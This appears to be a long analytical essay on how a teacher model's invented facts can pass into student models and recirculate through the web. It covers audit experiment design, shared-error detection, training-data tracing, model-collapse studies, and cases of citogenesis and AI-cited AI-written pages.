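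The audit need not be prohibitively expensive, because several experiments can share a pretraining run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) fitted ten experiments into one run of 210 billion tokens and reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. They also used short runs of continued training to check whether the experiments affected one another, and found negligible effects.

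Twenty texts per claim may be too few for such a long run. If the student accepted almost no claims in any arm, the experiment would show nothing. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a program that tested the model on some invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often those facts appeared. The final model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. An experimenter could first do the same with spare claims to find how many texts each claim needs, then use that number in the main arms.

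### How many claims each arm needs

Suppose the student accepts 20% of claims in one arm and 30% in another. The number of claims needed per arm to detect this difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 claims per arm. Four arms need 1,160 claims, which at 6,000 words each would take up less than 0.01% of Bordt and Pawelczyk's training run.

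Detecting smaller differences takes many more claims, such as about 1,090 per arm to tell 20% from 25%. If the experimenter makes three comparisons and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the original 290 rises to about 390. Asking about one claim in ten ways doesn't count as testing ten claims, because the answers depend on each other.

The experiment should also include more than one kind of student. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how often training text linked two competing answers to a keyword, starting from the same saved model each time. The model shifted toward the more frequent answer in all nine runs, but the effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. An experiment large enough to detect the effect in the Ministral model might miss it in the Llama model.

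### Shared mistakes as evidence of a common ancestor

Most developers won't run a four-arm experiment, but they can still check a finished student for the teacher's mistakes. The idea comes from textual criticism, the study of how texts change as people copy them. If two manuscripts of an old work share an odd mistake, one was probably copied from the other, or both were copied from a manuscript that already contained it. Shared correct words are little help in working out how the manuscripts are related, because any careful scribe would have kept them. The mistake also has to be one that two scribes were unlikely to make separately, so a skipped line is weak evidence because all scribes skip lines.

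Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this reasoning into a method for detecting copying between websites. Let ε be the chance that an independent source gets an item wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Each item on which two sources both give an answer multiplies the odds that they are dependent:

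| The two sources give | Multiply the odds by | With ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | cn/ε + 1 − c | 400 |
| The same right answer | c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c | 1.2 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is far stronger evidence that two sources are dependent than several shared correct answers. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two sources agreed about three researchers' employers, and the method initially estimated an 87% chance that the sources were dependent. The estimate fell to 18% once the method had identified the shared answers as correct.

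The figure of 400 assumes that all 100 wrong answers are equally likely. If one popular misconception accounts for half of all wrong answers, a match on it multiplies the odds by only about 8. If everyone who gets the question wrong gives the same answer, the factor is 4.2. Questions with many plausible wrong answers, such as who designed an obscure bridge, therefore make better tests than questions about popular myths.

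The method also can't show whether a student got an error from its teacher or both learned it from the same web page. Dong and colleagues note that two sources can similarly look dependent because both copied a third. The method can also miss copying when the teacher is accurate. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that shared mistakes reveal little when the copied source is good, since there are few mistakes to share.

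### Running the test with a control student

The shared-error test requires a control student of the same design and size, trained on the same corpus but with the original pages in place of the teacher's rewrites. The control may have no other access to those pages. If a page gives the wrong opening date and the control never sees it, the test will wrongly count the page's mistake as the teacher's.

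The developer collects questions with known answers, asks the teacher without showing it any source page, and keeps the questions it gets wrong. The student and the control then answer those questions. These invented results include two possible students:

| | Control | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the teacher gets wrong | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Also wrong | 300 | 250 | 150 |
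| Same wrong answer as the teacher | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| Share of joint errors that match | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of the teacher's errors repeated | 22.5% | 37.5% | 22.5% |

On questions that both the student and the teacher get wrong, students A and B each give the teacher's answer twice as often as the control does. But only student A repeats more of the teacher's errors than the control. Student B has corrected many of its other mistakes, so the errors it shares with the teacher make up a larger share of its remaining errors. A developer should calculate both percentages and check that the student repeats a larger percentage of the teacher's errors than the control does before concluding that it inherited them. By the sample-size formula above, about 140 teacher errors are enough to tell 22.5% from 37.5%.

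Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, ran a test of this kind on particle physics models that identify whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. They paired each of six teachers with each of five students, and compared each taught student with the same student trained without a teacher. In all thirty pairs, the taught student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms. When two teachers disagreed about a background event, a student was more likely to misclassify it if it had learned from the teacher that misclassified it.

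This second comparison would also be useful for rewritten corpora. If a control student trains on another teacher's rewrites of the same pages, the developer can see whether the original student repeats its own teacher's mistakes in particular. But the student models in Agarwal and colleagues' study learned from correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, not its prose. Their teachers also removed many more mistakes than they passed on, so inherited errors alone don't show that a teacher did more harm than good.

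Searching a student's output for the teacher's exact errors can miss a more general kind of inheritance. In *ErrOPD*, one teacher learned to write a made-up product number that appeared in none of its inputs. It did so in 148 of 800 samples, and a clean student never did. In a short training run with forward KL, the objective closest to ordinary training on text, students learned to depart from the real number but not to write the teacher's version, so a test that counted only the teacher's exact string would have detected no inheritance.

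### Separating accuracy from shared error

The number of errors that two models share depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how closely their errors are related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two for models that judge whether statements are true:

share of false statements both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

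Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is the earlier formula for two checkers, but with a separate error rate for each. Its second term is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose a teacher accepts 20% of false statements, a control accepts 30%, and the student accepts 15%. The control's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the teacher's, and the student's have a correlation of 0.4. Then 9.7% of false statements are accepted by both the teacher and the control, and 8.7% by both the teacher and the student. A developer who looked only at this overlap would miss the inheritance, because the overlap is smaller for the student even though its errors are more closely related to the teacher's.

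Gorbett and colleagues found that higher accuracy hid the correlation between real models' errors. They compared the written verdicts of fifteen open models with verdicts that a simple classifier derived from the models' internal numbers. With the classifier, the share of false statements accepted by both models in a pair fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this drop came from greater accuracy, and the errors were at least as correlated as before. The study covers pairs of existing models, not teachers and their students, but the formula applies to both.

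An auditor can prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. Each statement is paired with its negation, so exactly one of the two is true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three collections of questions, 8% to 37% of the statements both models accepted were false, and this check could prove shared errors amounting to 2% to 11%.

However, the consistency check works poorly for laundered claims, because it detects less as the student uses a false claim more consistently. A student that has learned Carrow's name well will accept "Carrow designed the bridge" and reject "Someone other than Carrow designed the bridge". If the teacher does the same, neither model contradicts itself, so the check does not detect the error.

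### Tracing an answer to training text

The shared-error test covers many answers at once. To investigate one answer, a developer can search the training text for its likely source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches an OLMo model's training data for runs of words from the model's answer. This method requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose corpus is secret.

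This kind of search works well for a distinctive name. Searching for "Edwin Carrow" would find all twenty-one texts, however much the teacher had varied the rest of the wording. This kind of search would work less well for a claim with no fixed wording, such as the claim that the town had long wanted a crossing. It can also find text that didn't influence the answer, such as an article about another Edwin Carrow.

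A model can reproduce text that an exact search of its training corpus would not find, so a failed search doesn't settle the question either. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an experiment in which a model had to complete sequences that had never appeared word for word in its training data, and it completed 74.4% of them exactly.

Influence methods try to measure cause instead of resemblance. They estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had less weight in training. A common approximation is

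influence of document d ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

g(answer) and g(d) describe how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of the answer and of the document. H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data holds those parameters in place. H is too large to calculate fully for a language model, so practical methods approximate it again.

These estimates can rank irrelevant text highly. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* warns that relying only on the most influential examples can be misleading, and recommends looking at patterns across many examples. The paper is about stated confidence, but a developer who checks only the top-ranked document for Carrow's name could be misled in the same way.

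Repetition can hide the influence of individual texts. Suppose a student names Carrow whenever it has trained on at least ten of the twenty-one texts. Removing any one text leaves twenty, so the answer stays the same. Each text has no influence when tested separately, but together they are the whole cause, so the developer has to test the chain as a group. For now, search and influence methods are good ways to find candidate texts, but confirming the cause requires training without those texts.

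### Removing the texts and training again

In a removal test, a developer trains two small models, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the suspect texts. If only the model trained on the full corpus names Carrow, the texts probably caused the answer. Wei and colleagues built their Hubble models in such matched sets, with and without inserted passages. To study the effect of timing, they also trained six models with the passages included only during particular periods of training.

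Both models should start from the same parameters and see the remaining text in the same order. Neutral text of the same length should replace the removed text. Otherwise, later documents would move to earlier training steps, and Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that text seen late in training has more effect on the final model.

Removing one page's chain may not be enough, so the developer should use the record of added claims to find every text that names Carrow or depends on the claim. Where possible, removing only the false claim is better, so that the two models don't also differ in what they learn about the opening date.

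Testing one false claim with two training runs is expensive, and chance differences between the runs can strongly affect the result. A developer with a good record of the teacher's errors can use two runs to test hundreds of claims together. The developer divides 580 known false claims at random into two groups, then trains one small model without the first group and another without the second. Each claim is then in one model's training data but not the other's, and each group has the 290 claims needed to tell a 20% error rate from a 30% one.

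Suppose the models give the false answer for 30% of the claims they trained on and 20% of those they didn't. The texts then account for 10 percentage points. The other 20 may come from other web pages or from the models' tendency to guess the same names as the teacher. A search of the corpus would have found matching texts for all the false answers in the 30%, including those the models would have given anyway.

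The small models may also fail to learn claims that the full-sized student learned. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure raised the probability of a fact more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. If neither small model names Carrow, the removal test provides no evidence about the larger student. The developer then has to increase the number of exposures or train a larger pair.

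## When the student's text becomes the next source

Removing Edwin Carrow's name from a corpus doesn't remove it from text that a student trained on that corpus has already written. Suppose someone asks the student for a short history of the Marrowick Bridge and posts the answer on a local website. A year later, a crawler collects the page, and another developer gives it to a teacher model to rewrite. This time the source already names Carrow as the bridge's designer, so the teacher doesn't have to guess.

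The name then appears in the source document, so it counts as a restated claim instead of an added one, and a check against the source will pass it. A more faithful teacher will preserve it more reliably. The second developer's provenance record will start at the website and give the page a new chain identifier, with no link to the first corpus. If three people have posted such answers, the record will list three source pages by three authors.

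The loop is shorter if a developer uses the student as the next teacher, as Musk planned to do with successive versions of Grok. The source page then doesn't have to mention Carrow, because the new teacher can supply the name from memory.

Most research on repeated use of model-written text is about repeated training, which changes both the text and the model. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeatedly rewriting a text with one fixed model changes only the text, and that the variety of sentences can increase or decrease.

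### What studies of model collapse measure

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when developers train models over several rounds on text written by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made it widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They finetuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. They then had the model write a continuation of each block, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

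Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a million mentions some fact, and each model writes a million documents for the next. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Once a fact is missing from one round's text, no later model can learn it from that text. False claims can be lost in the same way, so this process could also remove a teacher's one-off inventions. But a pipeline that turns one page into twenty texts makes an invention less rare, and so more likely to survive.

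Keeping the original data can prevent the breakdown. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small models on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training text, prediction error rose from round to round. When they added the output to all the earlier text, including the original stories, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of text doesn't fully explain this result, because error still rose when they replaced the old text with as much new synthetic text as the accumulated set contained.

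They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replace old data, the error after ten rounds is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the i-th round adds only 1/i² as much error as the first:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

However many rounds follow, the total never exceeds about 1.65.

These results are reassuring about prediction error, but they don't show what happens to a false claim. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used fictional stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as their real data, so the models had no facts to get wrong. In a sample from Shumailov and colleagues, even the model trained on real articles described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". Prediction error measures how well a model predicts real text as a whole, so one wrong date barely affects it.

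Keeping the original page about the Marrowick Bridge would help later models retain the opening date, but it would do little to stop Carrow's name from spreading, because the page doesn't name a designer.

Researchers also disagree about what collapse is. *Position* (2025) finds several conflicting definitions, sometimes within one paper. In some theoretical work, a model can train only on synthetic text without collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and concludes that collapse depends on whether unstable sources contaminate the data. But a stable source can still be wrong, as when a teacher wrongly names Carrow every time.

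### Factual accuracy over several rounds

A few later studies measure factual accuracy directly. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. After each round, they asked it exam questions on five subjects, including world religions and American history. With entirely synthetic text, the model soon began producing gibberish. With smaller synthetic shares, it went through a long stage in which it still answered in the right format, often with high confidence, but got more answers wrong.

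In one example, the question was why the Spanish had come to the Americas. The model trained on 25% synthetic text started with the right answer, expanding Spanish territory. By the sixth round it answered that they were escaping oppression at home, and gave this a probability of 0.94. The example is weaker evidence than it looks because the paper lists a right answer for the untrained starting model in two runs and a wrong one in the third, though that model should have been the same in every run. The study also didn't plant any false claims, so it shows that accuracy declined, not that a particular error was passed on.

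When Keisha and colleagues limited the training text to Wikipedia passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by about 0.05 percentage points per round, compared with 0.84 when they used general text.

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) tested continual pretraining, which is closer to how developers extend existing models. Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when the share of synthetic text was high, and realistic filtering of that text only partly reduced the decline.

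The most informative experiment on laundering is in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026). Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. Over ten rounds, each new model trained on a mixture of fresh, correct text and text written by the previous model. In some runs, people moved between rounds, so copied sentences became false. Le counted how often a model named a person's current city and how often it named a former one.

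Some series restarted from the original pretrained model in every round, and others continued training the previous round's model. These are the averages for rounds six to ten:

| Training | Correct, nobody moves | Correct, 40% move each round | Outdated city, 40% move each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% fresh text, restarted | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| 30% fresh text, continued | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Fresh text only | 55% | 53% | At most 3% |

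Continuing to train the same model helped a lot when the facts stayed the same, because the model accumulated them over the rounds. But it also kept facts that had become false. A developer who trains each model from the last one is likely to see both effects.

Unlike a teacher's inventions, Le's false claims had once been true. The models also saw fresh text that contradicted the old addresses. Nothing in the Marrowick corpus contradicts the name Carrow, so it might last longer than an outdated address. No experiment has followed an invented claim in this way.

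*ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a single case of the kind such an experiment would need to count. The original passage discusses the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling losses and reports that the head of the NBA denied having secretly suspended him. Over six stages of recursive training, the generated text quickly drifted into a coherent but false story, which the paper corrects by noting that the NBA never fined Jordan over gambling.

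*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, stating that an earlier model's factual errors become entrenched when a later model treats them as true. That is plausible, but the paper supports it with an early version of the work by Shumailov and colleagues, who measured prediction error and did not track individual false claims.

### How a small error rate grows

A simple model shows how much depends on the checks. Let e be the share of claims in a corpus that are false, a the share of true claims that each round replaces with false ones, and c the share of false claims that the checks then find and correct. The share after the next round is

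next e = (1 − c)(e + a(1 − e))

Suppose 2% of claims are false at the start and each round spoils 5% of the true ones. Without checks, the first round raises the false share to 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.9%, and five rounds raise it to about 24%. If the checks correct half of the false claims in every round, the share settles where the errors they correct balance the new ones:

a(1 − c) / (1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)) = 0.025 / 0.525 ≈ 4.8%

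If the checks delete false claims instead of correcting them, it settles slightly higher, at 5.3%, because the corpus shrinks.

A check can also catch half of the errors and still fail to stop the growth. A check against the source can find only what the latest teacher added, since older errors are already in the source. A check on truth fails in a similar way if it shares the teacher's false beliefs. In the last column of this table, the checker believes half of the teacher's false claims and corrects all the others:

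| Rounds | No checks | Check against the source finds half of new errors | Check on truth finds a random half of all errors | Check on truth always misses the same half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 13.7% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 64.9% | 40.9% | 4.8% | 40.3% |

The two checks on truth look equally good after one round but differ in later ones. A checker that misses errors at random has another chance to catch each error in the next round, but one that shares the false belief that Carrow designed the bridge will pass that claim in the twentieth round just as it did in the first. It may also "correct" a page that names the real designer, an effect the table doesn't include.

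The 5% error rate is an assumption, and a careful restating pipeline might do much better. At 1%, five unchecked rounds would raise the share of false claims from 2% to 6.8%. Mixing in original text also helps. If half of each round's corpus is original text with 2% false claims, the share settles at 6.7%, even with a 5% error rate and no checks. But that is an average over all claims, and the original text lowers it without correcting anything about the bridge.

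Le tested a similar formula on trained models. It predicts the share q of facts that the next model will get right:

next q = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q

Here φ is the chance that fresh text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that it has changed. Le estimated φ and σ from the runs in which nobody moved, then used them to predict the runs in which people moved. For facts mentioned a few times per round, the predictions were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The formula worked poorly for models that continued from their predecessors, so simple calculations like this may also work poorly for a system like Grok that is trained in successive versions.

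### Filters that keep what the model already believes

Filtering a model's output by the model's own confidence takes almost no extra work. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that, under certain conditions, a model can prevent collapse by discarding its low-confidence output, even with no real data. This could remove many random errors, but not errors the model is confident in.

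Filtering by plausibility can also make collapse worse. In one experiment, Le trained OPT-125m only on the half of its own output to which the model had assigned the highest probability. After ten rounds, the training text contained 5% of the rare words it had started with, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In a simpler model, a filter that selected for rare words preserved more of them but made the model worse at predicting real text, because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

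Developers therefore need some information from outside the loop in every round. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves for a simple statistical model that training with a steadily shrinking share of real data fails in the long run. The share could shrink in a web corpus without anyone deciding to reduce it, if people publish model-written text faster than they write their own.

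### False facts that went through Wikipedia and back

False claims acquired sources this way before language models could write encyclopedia articles. An editor adds an unsupported claim to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it without saying where it came from, and another editor cites the journalist's article as proof. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. The same fault misled intelligence agencies about uranium from Niger, except that in citogenesis the later report becomes the official source for the earlier one.

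In 2009, someone changed the release date of the Casio F-91W watch to 1991 in its Wikipedia article. The BBC repeated the date in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but the wrong date was hard to remove because editors generally regard the BBC as reliable. They restored the right year only after an American television station reported on the mistake in 2019, which gave them an article they could cite under Wikipedia's rules.

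A claim can also return after someone removes it. In 2007, an editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor removed this in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source dated 2011. Similarly, a developer who deletes Carrow's name and later crawls the web again could restore it, now with a page to support it.

Ordinary carelessness among publishers that look independent can be enough for this to happen. In 2008, a student added "Brazilian aardvark" to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, as another name for the animal. Several British newspapers later used the name, as did books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. Counting the publishers that used it would have made the name look very well supported.

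An invented name for an animal can become a real one if enough people use it, but a wrong release date for a watch or a wrong designer for a bridge stays wrong however many people repeat it.

### AI systems that cite AI-written pages

Language models can now write a web page, find it and repeat it. For *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering about a thousand questions. A detector classed 38.9% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing firm, and most of their questions were about comparing things such as products and restaurants, where AI-written pages are especially common. The figures also depend on the detector, so they are a rough guide to one part of the web.

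They then simulated the loop. A model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. A model then expanded one of the answers into an article, which replaced one of the pages, and the process repeated. Other versions replaced all the pages at once or added the new articles to a searchable collection. By the end, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations had collapsed, meaning that the ten answers all named the same things or paraphrased each other.

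A single article written by the model itself was often enough to start a collapse. On comparison questions, 22.8% of simulations had collapsed by the second round when one source was self-written, and 28.7% when every source was. The models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after Druck and Smith controlled for page quality.

These simulations measured how much the answers varied, not whether they were true. They left out factual questions, for which ten identical answers may simply be correct. The results still suggest that chance can decide which answer survives. For a question about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start but in none by the tenth round. If a model treats an invented fact the same way, one published article could have more influence than its share of the sources justifies.

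Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in 2025, is AI-written reference text. It started from Wikipedia's articles, and Grok generated further details, according to Masnick and Moody of the blog Techdirt, so it is elaboration on a very large scale. In January 2026, the *Guardian* found GPT-5.2 citing it. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* says the citations came in response to questions about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and about the historian Richard Evans. *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* (Rahul M, 2026) adds that the citations appeared on niche and sensitive topics. Those are also the topics on which a model has the fewest other pages to compare.

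Grokipedia remains a small source. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the search company Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about seventy times as many. The journalist Bill Adair found Grokipedia "littered with mistakes" but good at finding obscure details (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). A reader would struggle to tell obscure details that Grok found from ones it made up.

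Corrections can also stop while a site stays online. Masnick and Moody relay a Lawfare investigation that found Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026 without telling anyone. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that it was reviewing pages and edits again by late September. Any crawler or chatbot that read the site in the months between would have collected errors that readers had already reported.

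These reports establish that AI systems use AI-written pages as sources, but none of them traces a false claim all the way from one model's guess, through a published page, into another model's training.

Much of the rest depends on people, who can either look something up or ask a model and publish what it tells them. Le models what happens if they always choose the option with the greater net benefit. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it independently subtracts 0.3. People will ask the model as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. As more of them do so, less independently researched text reaches the next model and its accuracy falls, until it settles at 70% and people are no better off than they were without a model.

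The result changes if people can check an answer with little effort. If the effort of checking is set at 0.05 and those who find an error look up the truth, accuracy settles at about 93%. This result is theoretical, and Le hasn't tested it with real users. It also assumes that a check compares the answer with the world. Someone who checks Carrow's name by following a link to a page that another model wrote gets no benefit from the effort.
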